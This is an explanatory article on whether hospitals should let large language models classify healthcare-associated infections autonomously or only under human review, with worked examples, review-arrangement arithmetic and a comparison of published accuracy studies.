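# Autonomous or supervised: language models in hospital infection surveillance and the human oversight they need

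## What is infection surveillance, and who does it?

Infection surveillance in a hospital is the systematic counting of infections that patients acquire while receiving care, known as healthcare-associated infections (HAIs). Much of the counting involves three kinds: central line-associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI), in patients with a catheter in one of the large vessels near the heart; catheter-associated urinary tract infection (CAUTI); and surgical site infection (SSI). An infection preventionist, a trained professional and often a nurse, usually decides which cases count by reading the patient's chart and applying written criteria. Large language models can now read those charts too, so hospitals must choose how much of the decision to hand over to them.

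The latest national figures for the US come from a survey that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention released in July (CDC, 2026). On any given day in 2023, about 1 in 38 hospital patients had at least one HAI, compared with 1 in 31 in 2015. The 2023 sample covered 13,653 patients in 218 hospitals across ten states, and 355 of them had an infection. CIDRAP's *CDC survey data show decline in healthcare-associated infections at US hospitals* reports that in the 151 hospitals that took part in both years, patients were 27% less likely to have an HAI in 2023 than in 2015, after adjustment for other factors. Nationally, there were an estimated 518,000 HAIs in 2023, and 61% of them had no link to a device or procedure. If the same proportion held in a single hospital, counting every CLABSI, CAUTI and SSI correctly would still miss more than half of its HAIs. For the survey, trained staff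 read patients' records and applied the definitions that hospitals use for routine reporting.

### What the counts are for

Those definitions come from the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), the system through which US hospitals report HAIs to CDC. *Microorganisms Linked to Health Care–Associated Infections* (Abner, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) states that NHSN went online in 2005 and that more than 38,500 facilities were reporting to it by November 2024. CDC's *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (2026) lists the network's official purposes as finding infection problems within a facility, benchmarking prevention efforts, meeting state and federal reporting mandates and, ultimately, eliminating HAIs.

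The plainest use is local. Good technique in inserting and managing a line prevents CLABSIs, so a ward whose count climbs from one quarter to the next has reason to look at how its staff handle lines. Comparison between hospitals is harder, because a cancer centre will have more infections than a small community hospital even if both do everything right. CDC's answer is the standardized infection ratio (SIR):

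$$\text{SIR} = \frac{\text{observed infections}}{\text{predicted infections}}$$

The predicted number comes from a statistical model of national data from a baseline period, and it adjusts for differences such as the type of ward. A ratio above 1 means more infections than the model predicts. The numbers going in are often small. In CDC's *Bloodstream Infection Event* (2026), the protocol that governs CLABSI counting, the national estimate is 18,100 CLABSIs a year; spread over the 5,400 or so hospitals that CDC expects to complete the network's annual survey, that is three or four each. Take a hospital with 4 predicted and 6 observed. Its SIR is 1.5, and if a reviewer reclassifies one case it drops to 1.25. (Below one predicted infection, CDC does not calculate the ratio at all.)

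These ratios are public. CDC's *Current HAI Progress Report* (2026) tracks them against a 2015 baseline and links to Medicare's website for comparing hospitals. CIDRAP reports that since 2015 Medicare has also cut payments to the quarter of hospitals that perform worst on HAIs and other hospital-acquired conditions. A separate Medicare quality programme requires hospitals to submit their data quarterly, and in January 2026 it added CLABSIs and CAUTIs on cancer wards. According to CDC's *NHSN eNewsletter* (2026), those figures affect payment for fiscal year 2028. Hospitals therefore have money at stake when they decide which of their own cases count.

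### From a flagged culture to a report

Work on a possible CLABSI starts with a positive blood culture. *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* describes the process at Stanford Health Care. Software in the electronic record flags patients who have spent 48 hours in hospital, have had a central line for at least three days and have a positive culture. These are candidate cases, which have not yet been confirmed or ruled out. An infection preventionist reads the chart and makes a first determination of whether the case meets the criteria. The lead preventionist then evaluates it. If the two disagree, or doubts remain, the case goes to the wider infection prevention group, which includes the medical director or co-director. The preventionist documents the findings on a standard NHSN form in the record system.

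Surveillance staff rule out many candidate infections early. *Reducing central line-associated bloodstream infections (CLABSI) by improved identification* describes a trial in which staff used preliminary culture results to start looking for the source of an infection sooner. Of 711 events, reviewers dismissed 398 as ineligible and sent 313 to the infection prevention team, which ruled out another 133 and left 180, about a quarter of the total, for further assessment with the clinical teams. Staff found a source other than the line in 29 events. The reported CLABSI rate fell by about 16%, from 1.608 to 1.357 per 1,000 days of line use, because staff found more of these other sources. The number of bacteraemias (bacteria in the blood) per patient with a line stayed constant.

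Besides identifying cases, the preventionist needs to know how many patients had a central line each day to calculate an infection rate. In the manual method, someone on every ward counts these patients at the same hour each day. CDC accepts electronic counts only after a hospital has shown, for three consecutive months, that they stay within 5% of the manual counts.

How much of a preventionist's week surveillance takes depends on which tasks are counted. Medical Xpress (2018) reported on a study in the Providence health system that put surveillance and related work at 51% of preventionists' hours; the preventionists interviewed there agreed that walking the wards and teaching staff would be a better use of their time. A more recent Canadian paper, *Minimum data cleaning recommendations for infection prevention and control*, cites an estimate of 45%. Case review alone may take much less.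 *Development and implementation of a centralized surveillance infection prevention program* describes a hospital system that moved the work from local preventionists to a central team. The local staff had averaged 6.5 hours a week on HAI surveillance, with a median of zero. The four members of the central team together spent 87 hours a week on it, reviewed about 1,500 microbiology results and reported 42 infections, or roughly 36 results and two hours of work per infection.

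CDC's own estimates of the paperwork support this. CDC allows 45 minutes for each bloodstream infection form, 25 for a urinary tract infection and 13 for a surgical site infection, and expects respondents across the network to spend 3.5 million hours a year on reporting. Nearly half of that, 1.65 million hours, is for a single form that counts patient days and device days in intensive care and on ordinary wards. The three infection forms together take under 100,000 hours. They cover only reported events, which leaves out the hours preventionists spend reading charts and concluding that a case does not count, so the real share of case review must be larger. Even so, a model that reads clinical notes would leave much of the workload unchanged.

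Preventionists want relief from their workload. *What Is the IP Paradox?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that 67% of 78 survey respondents said they were understaffed, and it identifies surveillance and data collection as the biggest drain on their time. The sample is small and was recruited through LinkedIn, so the percentage is weak evidence. But APIC, the profession's main US association, is also pushing for relief. In January it published a white paper on central surveillance teams, partly to free preventionists for work on the wards (APIC, 2026).

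### One determination, step by step

The criteria are easiest to follow through an example, here with an invented patient. The rules come from the bloodstream protocol and CDC's *Identifying Healthcare-associated Infections (HAI) for NHSN Surveillance* (2026), which sets the time limits.

A man with leukaemia enters a ward on 1 June for chemotherapy, and on 2 June a doctor places a central line. On 9 June he has a fever of 38.6 °C, and the skin around an old chest-drain site is red and swollen. The laboratory cultures soft tissue from the site and reports "Staphylococcus species" without identifying it further. On 10 June a nurse takes blood in two separate draws, and both grow coagulase-negative staphylococci, a group of bacteria that normally live on skin. His white-cell count is below 500 per cubic millimetre on both days. The doctor writes that the drain site is the source, prescribes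 an antibiotic and leaves the line in.

A line becomes eligible on its third calendar day of use in an inpatient ward. The day of placement is day 1, so this line has been eligible since 4 June.

The seven-day infection window runs from three days before the first positive blood culture was drawn to three days after, here 7 to 13 June. Every element of the criteria has to fall inside it. The date of event is the day the first element appears in the window. For this patient, that element is the fever on 9 June, his ninth day in hospital. An infection is healthcare-associated if its date of event is the third day in hospital or later, and present on admission if it is earlier. The line was in place on 9 June, so the infection can still be a CLABSI.

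The evidence required under the protocol depends on the organism. For a recognised pathogen such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, one positive culture is enough, even if the patient has no symptoms. Skin bacteria can get into a sample as the needle goes in, so the preventionist needs to find the same organism in two separate draws on the same or consecutive days, along with fever, chills or low blood pressure. This patient meets both conditions. If only one draw had grown skin staphylococci, the result would have counted as contamination, not a CLABSI, even if the doctor had treated him for a bloodstream infection.

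The doctor believes the bloodstream infection spread from the drain site, which would make it "secondary" and therefore not a CLABSI. That opinion does not affect the count, because a physician's diagnosis is evidence only where the definition lists it as an element, and the bloodstream criteria do not. The count depends on whether the other site meets its own written definition and, for a soft-tissue infection, whether its culture matches the blood. The drain site meets its definition, but its culture was reported as "Staphylococcus species", which could be coagulase-negative or coagulase-positive. CDC gives almost exactly this situation as an example of organisms that do not match. If the laboratory had reported coagulase-negative staphylococci from the wound as well, the same illness would not have counted as a CLABSI.

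The last exclusion to check is NHSN's category for mucosal barrier injury. Chemotherapy can damage the lining of the mouth and gut, and microbes may then enter the blood there rather than through a catheter, so CDC leaves these cases out of the CLABSI ratio. The patient's white-cell counts qualify because they were below 500 on two separate days within the window. His bacteria don't qualify, because when a case depends on repeated cultures of a common organism, only viridans streptococci and *Rothia* are eligible. If he had had the yeast *Candida* in his blood instead, his case would have been classed as mucosal barrier injury and would not have affected the hospital's ratio.

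So this is a CLABSI, attributed to the ward where he was on 9 June. Until 22 June, staff add any new organism found in his blood to the same event.

The doctor may well be right about the drain site. A diagnosis guides one patient's treatment and draws on whatever the doctor knows or suspects. A surveillance definition, the fixed set of criteria for the count, has to be applied the same way in thousands of hospitals, and CDC accepts some clinically odd results to achieve that. Training slides from SPICE (2026), an infection control programme at the University of North Carolina, put a "not equal" sign between the two. The default also counts against the hospital. Under CDC's *FAQs*, staff must report a CLABSI whenever an eligible line was present and no other site meets its written criteria. Someone with excellent clinical judgement who had never read the manual would get this case wrong.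 Knowing last year's manual might not be enough either, because the rules change. For January 2026, CDC (2026) added an exclusion for patients with a total artificial heart and lengthened the infection window for bone infections to 21 days.

### Reading the notes, and scoring the reader

Much of the case above is arithmetic on dates and laboratory results, which conventional software handles well, but the redness at the drain site probably appears only in a note that a nurse or doctor typed. Earlier software struggled with such notes because it mostly searched for set words and codes, while clinicians record the same finding in many ways, abbreviate it, negate it ("no redness at site") and scatter the details over several days. *Systematic scoping review of automated systems* found nine studies of automated surveillance for catheter-related bloodstream infections between 2000 and 2021, and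 in most of them full automation had meant adjusting the definition of infection, with a possible loss of information. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and as a result it can answer questions about a passage that was not in that text.

Researchers score a chart reader, human or machine, by comparing its determinations with a reference standard, a set of determinations they treat as correct. Preventionists usually supply the standard, and they do not always agree with one another. Suppose a system judges 200 candidate cases, of which 40 are CLABSIs by the reference standard. It finds 36 of the 40 and wrongly adds 16 of the other 160, so it reports 52. Suppose also that the predicted number was 40.

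| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true infections that the system finds | 36 of 40 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of non-infections that it correctly rules out | 144 of 160 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of the cases it calls infections that really are | 36 of 52 = 69% |
| Standardized infection ratio | Observed infections divided by predicted infections | 52 ÷ 40 = 1.3 |

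The true ratio is 40 ÷ 40, or 1.0. A system that correctly classifies 90% of infections and 90% of non-infections has made an average hospital look 30% worse than average, because there were four times as many non-infections to misclassify. The distortion grows as true cases become rarer. If only 10 of the 200 candidates were real CLABSIs, a system with the same accuracy would report 28, and fewer than a third of those would be real.

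## How does an autonomous system differ from a supervised one?

A system is autonomous when its determinations enter the official count without a person reviewing each one, and supervised when a person reviews its output before the determination is final. The term "supervised" doesn't specify which output the person reviews. Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking on 70 invented cases and concluded that language models were unsuitable for autonomous classification but might serve as supervised decision support. A hospital could follow that advice by having a preventionist check every case, or only the third that the model classifies as infections, and these two policies would produce different counts from the same patients.

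Engineers have long graded automation on scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch and press an off switch. Such scales usually give a system one level for a whole task, which is too coarse here, since a person may check only a model's "yes" answers. Wu, Langford and colleagues (2025), in *Chatting new territory*, listed three jobs a model could do in surveillance: flag relevant passages for a reviewer, assign a preliminary classification, or complete the determination for direct reporting to CDC. Splitting the second job by which classifications a person reviews gives five arrangements in all.

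Suppose a hospital has 1,000 candidate cases, of which 300 are real infections, and a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The model finds 270 infections and misses 30. It correctly rules out 665 of the other 700 cases and wrongly flags 35 as infections. That makes 305 positives, 695 negatives and 65 errors. The last column below assumes that reviewers correct every error in the cases they review, which is optimistic.

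| Arrangement | Cases people review | Model errors a person could still see | Infections reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model summarises the chart, a person decides | 1,000 | Any misstatement or omission, but only by opening the chart | 300 |
| Model drafts a determination, a person confirms every one | 1,000 | All 65 | 300 |
| Model screens, people review only its positives | 305 | The 35 false positives | 270 |
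| Model decides, people review uncertain cases and a sample | 190 | About 38, on the assumptions given below | About 290 |
| Model decides and reports, with no review | 0 | None | 305 |

### When a person reviews every case

A model that only summarises charts doesn't determine whether a patient has an infection, so the sensitivity and specificity above don't describe it, but its errors can still cause a miscount. A reviewer can catch an invented fever by checking the notes, but an omitted fever is harder to catch because nothing in the summary prompts the reviewer to look for it. Basnet, Mull and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities*, cite earlier evaluations suggesting that omissions are the more common error in health-care summaries, and they found no inventions in the summaries of their own 100 charts. If the summaries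 omitted the deciding finding in each of the same 30 infections, a preventionist who read only the summaries would miss all 30.

Basnet and colleagues studied infections of pacemakers and similar implanted heart devices in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. They pasted clinical notes into a secure version of GPT-4o, which first organised the findings and then drafted a determination. This took 5 to 7 minutes a chart, compared with an average of 25 for manual review. The model recognised all 50 infections in the sample but correctly attributed only 39 of the 46 that followed from a recent procedure. Most of the errors occurred because it got dates or their order wrong. A reviewer who knows the date of the operation can catch such errors quickly.

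Other errors are hard to see even when someone reads the draft carefully. In the Stanford trial, *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections*, the model received only the blood culture results and the last two progress notes. It disagreed with the preventionists on 17 of 40 cases, 11 of them because it lacked facts recorded elsewhere in the chart, such as an infection already present on admission. When the researchers supplied those facts, the model corrected its answer in 10 of the 11 cases. Even a stronger model working from the same two notes could produce a well-reasoned draft that is wrong, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the draft what the other notes contain.

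A person who confirms every determination could catch all 65 errors in the example but may miss some. IVTeam's *Artificial intelligence to identify CLABSI* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 study by Morgan and colleagues, in which staff from 11 hospitals reviewed 220 bloodstream infections. The model alone was wrong on 22 of them, and staff working with the model were wrong on 15. Having a person on every case removed about a third of the errors, and with numbers this small the difference could be chance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for systems that ask the user only to approve. The tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking is called automation bias. If a hospital's reviewers accepted every draft, it would report 305 infections, the same number as with no reviewers, despite paying for 1,000 reviews.

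### When people review only the positives

Here the reviewers open 305 charts, remove the 35 false positives and report 270 infections. Their workload falls by about 70%. Nobody opens the other 695 charts, so the 30 infections among them stay missed. The model is supervised only on its positives and is autonomous on its negatives, because those are final without review.

European researchers call this "semi-automated" surveillance. In *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, van der Werff, van Rooden and colleagues (2025) explain that patients the software does not flag are counted as free of infection. They add that semi-automated systems generally need high sensitivity, while fully automated ones need high specificity. The difference arises because a reviewer who checks only flagged patients can remove false alarms but cannot find missed infections.

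It also means that human corrections can only lower the count. If the national model predicted 300 infections for this hospital and 300 occurred, its standardized infection ratio should be 1.0, but with only 270 counted it would publish 0.9. Hospitals gain from low counts, so their staff have little reason to look for the missing 30. A more sensitive model would shrink the error, but any infections it still missed would favour the hospital.

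A real hospital provides an example close to the invented one. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Nordman, Najjuuko and colleagues (2026) tested a system on 919 possible CAUTIs at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, 291 of which preventionists had confirmed. GPT-4o searched the notes for symptoms, and fixed rules then determined whether each case was a CAUTI. The system found 262 of the 291, missed 29, and flagged 41 that preventionists had not confirmed. Nordman and colleagues calculate that reviewing only the 303 positives would have cut the reviewers' workload by about 66%, and they expect a human "quality control" step to remain necessary. They also consider a sensitivity of 90% inadequate for surveillance. Reviewers who checked only the positives would not have seen the 29 missed cases. In 15 of these, preventionists had found a symptom that was absent from the records the system received,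 so the evidence would have remained in charts that nobody reviewed.

However, when experts in the same study re-examined the disagreements, they found that 8 of the 29 "missed" cases had never met the definition, and that 32 of the 41 "false" positives were real CAUTIs that the preventionists had overlooked. On the corrected figures, the system flagged 294 real infections, while the hospital's own review of all 919 cases had found 283. Reviewing only the positives would therefore have found slightly more infections than the full review, provided that reviewers recognised those 32 infections on a second look. The number of infections that both the system and the preventionists missed is unknown.

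Positives-only review can also seem safer than the evidence shows. At Stanford, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, ran GPT-4o-mini on the notes from 5,299 operations. It flagged 1,722, including all 146 known surgical site infections. Preventionists who took part felt more confident that "a no is really a no". But the 146 came from the hospital's routine surveillance, in which people read only charts that software had selected. An infection that both the software and the model missed would not have been counted as one of the model's errors.

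Hospitals have let software rule out infection in some patients for years, because staff often read only the charts it flags. *Automating surveillance for healthcare-associated infections* calls this trigger-based surveillance. At Barnes-Jewish, preventionists never review a patient without a positive urine culture. The definition of CAUTI requires a positive culture, so this filter misses a true case only when the data are wrong. A language model rules out infection by interpreting the notes, so it can also miss a case by misreading accurate notes.

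### When people review exceptions, or nothing

A hospital could instead let the model decide and have people review only the cases it marks as uncertain, plus a random sample of the rest. How well this works depends on how many of the model's errors are among the cases it marks. Suppose it marks 100 cases, which include 25 of its 35 false positives and 10 of its 30 misses, and reviewers correct all of them. The other 900 cases still contain 30 errors, and a random sample of 90 would find about three. The sample is mainly for estimating how often the model errs, including among the negatives. After 190 reviews, the hospital has a count of about 290 infections, which includes some that the model missed.

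If the model marked cases as uncertain at random, the 100 marked cases would contain six or seven errors instead of 35. Basnet and colleagues warn that these models can sound overconfident when they are wrong. Missing records make this worse, because a model that never received the culture result that decides a case may not mark that case as uncertain.

Without review, the hospital reports 305 infections. Nobody sees any of the 65 errors before the hospital reports the figures, and afterwards they are found only if an outside auditor or a doctor goes back to the chart. A system can run this way without a language model. *First results of a national deployment*, for example, describes a fully automated CLABSI algorithm in Swiss intensive care units.

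The count of 305 is much closer to the true 300 than the 270 that positives-only review produces, but only because the false positives happen to nearly cancel the misses. When infections are rarer, the false positives far outnumber the misses, as in the earlier 200-case example. Even when the total is right, the list of patients is wrong. A ward that studied its 305 cases to learn what had happened would spend time on 35 patients who had no countable infection.

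### What an error costs

For official counts, the main problem is that differences in oversight distort comparisons between hospitals. Suppose three hospitals have identical patients, the same model and 300 predicted infections each. One confirms every draft, one reviews only positives and one reviews nothing. Even with flawless reviewers, they would publish ratios of 1.00, 0.90 and 1.02, and anyone reading the public tables would mistake the gap for a difference in care. A hospital's choice of review arrangement is therefore part of the measurement, just as the definition of infection is.

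Errors matter less in extra internal surveillance, because the alternative is usually no count at all. Basnet and colleagues note that most health systems lack comprehensive surveillance of heart-device infections. The VA performed 12,927 of these procedures in 27 months, and reading every chart at 25 minutes each would have taken about 5,400 hours. An older machine-learning filter reduced the number to 334, which a person working with the language model could review in roughly 33 hours. The filter probably misses some infections, but no ratio or payment depends on them, and without the system the hospitals would have counted none. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A false trend is a larger danger, and could appear if a change of model alters the count when nothing on the wards has changed. Basnet and colleagues would keep human review even if full automation became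 possible, because reading a case often shows why the infection happened. The same reasoning could apply to many of the 61% of HAIs that have no link to a device or procedure.

In an outbreak investigation, the system's output is a lead that someone has to follow up, for example by inspecting equipment or watching how staff work. A missed lead can leave a contaminated instrument in use. False leads take up investigators' time, and there can be many of them. *The future of automated infection detection* cites a study in which an older tool, WHONET-SaTScan, looked for similar bacteria close together in place and time and flagged 168 suspected outbreaks, of which six involved true transmission.

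EDS-HAT, a system in use at a University of Pittsburgh hospital, starts from better evidence because the hospital sequences the genomes of selected bacteria every week. Close matches suggest that patients belong to the same outbreak. To investigate how the bacteria spread, EDS-HAT uses a script and a statistical algorithm, not a language model. The script extracts staff names from clinical notes. The algorithm compares the outbreak's patients with others who were in the hospital during the previous 30 days, to find a procedure, staff member or ward that the infected patients shared unusually often.

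Sundermann, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence enhances genomic surveillance in healthcare outbreak investigations*, ran the algorithm on 172 past outbreaks involving 476 patients. Manual review had found a transmission route for 292 patients, and the algorithm found the same route for 223 of them, a sensitivity of 76%. It also proposed 37 routes that reviewers had not identified, of which 16 were through procedures, 14 through staff and 7 through wards. In one outbreak of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, five patients on different units had all received care from the same person. These routes are plausible but unconfirmed. Only 18 of the 37 concerned patients for whom reviewers had found no route; the others were additional or alternative explanations.

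The algorithm missed the reviewers' route for 69 patients. In 27 cases the infection came from another facility, which EDS-HAT was not designed to cover. In 18 the route had no billing code, so the algorithm had no record of the exposure. In another 20, an infected patient had contaminated a place or a piece of equipment and the next patient caught the infection from it. The algorithm cannot find that pattern because it assumes that one shared exposure came before both infections, though a redesigned version might. In the remaining four, it ranked the route too low.

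The algorithm currently runs about a month behind events, so in a live outbreak people have to start the search without it. Reviewers and the algorithm together linked 310 of the 476 patients to a route, compared with at most 245 for the algorithm alone.

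## How accurately do language models classify infections from real patient records?

In tests on real patient records, language models usually find at least 90% of known infections, but they are much worse at ruling out cases that do not count. Published specificities for models working alone range from 35% to 76% for the three main kinds of infection. Most of these tests used OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, and nearly all used a hospital's past determinations as the reference standard.

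### Bloodstream and urinary tract infections

The Stanford CLABSI trial, *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections*, tested GPT-4 Turbo through the hospital's secure chat tool. It included 20 consecutive patients with confirmed CLABSIs and 20 randomly selected patients whom preventionists had reviewed and ruled out. Given each patient's culture results and two progress notes, the model identified 16 of the 20 CLABSIs (80% sensitivity) but correctly ruled out only 7 of the other 20 patients (35% specificity).

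When the researchers supplied facts that the two notes lacked, sensitivity rose to 90% (18 of 20) and specificity to 75% (15 of 20). These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers changed the input only for the 11 cases in which they had traced a wrong answer to a missing fact, and someone had to read the charts to find out what was missing. With a longer and messier record, some of the 23 answers that were already right might have been wrong. Wu and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept, which seems fair for 40 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the original sensitivity runs from 58% to 93%. The published interval for the original specificity, 33.3% to 86.5%, does not fit 7 correct answers out of 20; a standard exact calculation gives about 15% to 59%.

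Half the patients in the trial had CLABSIs, a higher proportion than most hospitals would see among their candidate cases. If one candidate in five had a real CLABSI, a model with the original accuracy would report 68 infections per 100 candidates, of which 16 would be real. With the improved figures, it would report 38, of which 18 would be real, so without review the hospital's standardized infection ratio would be nearly twice its true value. The Stanford researchers had a screening tool in mind, and they argue that even a low specificity would save work because preventionists currently read every candidate's chart. At the original accuracy, reading only the positives would spare them about a third of the charts but miss a fifth of the infections.

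The researchers supplied only two notes and left out the NHSN rules because the tool capped the amount of text it would accept. Models now accept far more text, so a hospital repeating the trial could include the rules and much more of the chart. The Stanford figures suggest that this could matter more than using a more capable model. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the preventionists rose from 57.5% to 82.5% once it had the missing facts.

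Morgan, AlShanqeeti and colleagues (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence to identify central line-associated bloodstream infections*, tested a model on 220 bloodstream infections, some CLABSIs and some not, at 11 VA hospitals. They gave the model CDC's definitions, clinical data and standardised prompts. Twenty-four infection control nurses and physicians went back over the cases. The model alone classified 198 cases correctly (90.0%), and staff working with the model classified 205 correctly (93.2%). A second expert working without the model reviewed 110 of the cases and classified 97 correctly (88.2%).

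The 95% confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the three with confidence. They run from 85.3% to 93.6% for the model alone, from 89.0% to 96.1% for staff with the model, and from 80.1% to 93.6% for the second expert. The safe conclusion is that the model did about as well as a second expert. Results also varied less from hospital to hospital when staff used the model than when experts repeated the review without it, which is useful because the measure exists partly to compare hospitals.

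In this study, a determination counted as accurate if it agreed with either the hospital's original report or a panel of two physicians who settled disagreements. Cases on which every review agreed never reached the panel, so any error that all the reviewers shared counted as correct. Read literally, the definition also accepts both answers in a case where the panel overruled the hospital. Both features raise the accuracy figures for people as well as for the model. Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed infections from false ones. The model would score 90% whether it missed 22 CLABSIs, which would lower the hospitals' counts, or reported 22 false ones, which would raise them.

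The model was probably GPT-4o, which several of the same researchers used in a related study of 52 bloodstream infections, also at 11 VA hospitals. AlShanqeeti, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) published that study as an abstract, which appears under the title of an unrelated one, *226 Patterns and Gaps in Mpox Vaccination at NYC Health + Hospitals*. They asked the model two looser questions, where the bacteria had most likely come from and whether the hospital could have prevented the infection. Reviewers who could see the model's answers agreed with it on the source in 35 of the 52 cases (67%) and on preventability in 20 (39%). Some of the disagreement may be ordinary difference of opinion, since no written definition settles whether an infection was preventable. But a hospital that trusts a model to apply the CLABSI criteria shouldn't assume the model can also explain why the infections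 are happening.

Stevenson, McHugh and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model for surveillance of central line-associated bloodstream*, compared model-assisted with manual review at a children's hospital. They report high sensitivity and specificity for both CLABSIs and secondary bloodstream infections, and high satisfaction among the preventionists. The abstract doesn't name the model or give figures for these findings, so they can't be compared with the other results. They do suggest that the approach can work in children, whose charts differ from those of the mostly older patients in VA hospitals.

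Samples are also small for urinary tract infections. Alshanqeeti, Coffey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence vs Experts for Detection of Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract*, tested a model on 42 cases, of which 21 were catheter-associated urinary tract infections. The model found 20 of the 21 infections (95.2%) and correctly ruled out 16 of the other 21 cases, a specificity of 76.2%. With so few cases, its true specificity could be from about 53% to 92%. When experts reviewed the model's output, specificity rose to 90%, equivalent to correcting three of its five false positives. The Barnes-Jewish study by Nordman and colleagues was far larger, but it tested GPT-4o together with fixed rules, not on its own.

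### Surgical site infections

Monitoring surgical site infections means checking thousands of surgical patients to find the few in every hundred who develop one, and the evidence may not appear until weeks after they have gone home.

At Stanford, Miranti and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o, direct access to the medical record. Given the name of the procedure, the tool checked the patient's notes from the surveillance period against the NHSN criteria for superficial, deep and organ-space infections. It was not given laboratory results or scans. It flagged all 146 known infections among the 5,299 operations, but also 1,576 patients whom preventionists had not counted, for a specificity of 69.4%. If the tool had reported on its own, Stanford's count would have been 1,722 instead of 146. Only 8.5% of the patients it flagged had a known infection, so a preventionist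 would read about 12 charts to confirm one.

Finding all 146 infections is statistically compatible with missing one in 40, even apart from any that routine surveillance missed. The saving in work is also uncertain, because Stanford already uses software called Bugsy to choose which charts preventionists read. Miranti and colleagues calculate that the model cut the screening load by 66%, from 5,299 charts to 1,722, but preventionists at Stanford don't currently open all 5,299. Miranti and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may be an overestimate and call for a direct comparison with Bugsy. If Bugsy selects fewer than 1,722 charts, replacing it with the model would add work. The saving is more plausible in a hospital whose record system has no such filter.

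In debriefs, two of the preventionists who tried the tool had mixed views of it, though so small a sample is weak evidence. They called it an "extra set of eyes" and thought it could extend surveillance to operations that the hospital does not currently monitor. Neither expected it to replace them, but they worried about its cost and expected it to take more of their time. They considered the missing laboratory results, paper documents and outside records essential to their own decisions. They also wanted training and a role in designing the tool from the start, because they needed to know where its data came from before they could trust it.

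In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-4 for the detection of surgical site infections*, Badia, Casanova-Portoles and colleagues ran a similar test on 122 patients who had had bowel surgery at two hospitals in Catalonia. They gave GPT-4 Turbo every note staff wrote in the 60 days after surgery, in a mixture of Catalan and Spanish. The reference standard was better than most because it came from VINCat, a regional surveillance programme with outside audits, whose staff follow every patient for at least 30 days and use the full record. The model found all 59 infections and correctly ruled out infection in 34 of the other 63 patients, a specificity of 54%.

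Some of those false alarms arose because Badia and colleagues counted an infection as positive whether the model called it "certain" or merely "suspected", to avoid missing any. The gap between the two hospitals is harder to explain. With the same model and instructions, specificity was 82% at one and 31% at the other, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Badia and colleagues suspect that staff at the two hospitals differ in how much they write down, or how well. Random variation in the model's answers does not explain the gap, because two people ran every case separately and got the same result each time. A hospital that bought such a tool based on the first hospital's figures could get several times as many false alarms as it expected.

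Chakraborty, Tarczy-Hornoch and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Identification of Surgical Site Infections From Electronic Medical Records*, used the language model only to summarise notes. They studied 29,980 operations at two University of Washington hospitals; 4% of the operations led to infections. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, condensed each relevant note to under 100 words, with instructions to emphasise infection and antibiotics. A separate neural network then processed the summaries in date order, together with temperatures, white-cell counts and other structured data, and produced a score for each operation. The researchers trained this network on 70% of the operations, tuned it on another 10% and tested it on the remaining 20%, about 6,000.

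Unlike a yes or no answer, a score lets the hospital choose the threshold for flagging an operation. At a threshold that caught 90% of infections, 38% of the flagged operations had real infections, which means reviewing about 2.6 charts for each infection found. That implies a specificity of about 94%, far higher than the prompted models achieved. A simpler neural network without the language model's summaries required 3.8 charts per infection, so the summaries seem to have helped, though the two networks also differed in other ways. At the chosen threshold, the system still misses one infection in ten, and training it takes thousands of past operations with known outcomes. Both hospitals belong to the same health system, and nobody knows yet how well the network would do elsewhere.

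### The results compared

The table gives results for the model alone unless it states otherwise.

| Study and infection | Model | What the model read | Sample | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* | GPT-4 Turbo | Culture results and two notes; missing facts added later | 40 patients, 20 with CLABSI | Hospital's infection prevention group | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 35%; with missing facts, 90% and 75% |
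| Morgan and colleagues, CLABSI | Probably GPT-4o | Clinical data and CDC definitions | 220 bloodstream infections, 11 hospitals | Original hospital report or two-physician panel | Accuracy 90.0%; with staff, 93.2%; second expert without the model, 88.2% |
| Alshanqeeti and colleagues, CAUTI | Probably GPT-4o | Patient records | 42 cases, 21 with CAUTI | Infection control experts | Sensitivity 95.2%, specificity 76.2% |
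| Miranti and colleagues, SSI | GPT-4o-mini | Notes only | 5,299 operations, 146 with SSI | Routine surveillance | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 69.4% |
| Badia and colleagues, SSI | GPT-4 Turbo | Notes only, 60 days | 122 patients, 59 with SSI | Audited regional programme | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 54% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, SSI | Llama 3 summaries plus a trained network | Notes, laboratory values, temperatures, antibiotics | About 6,000 test operations, 4% with SSI | Two national registries | Sensitivity set at 90%; 38% of flagged cases real |

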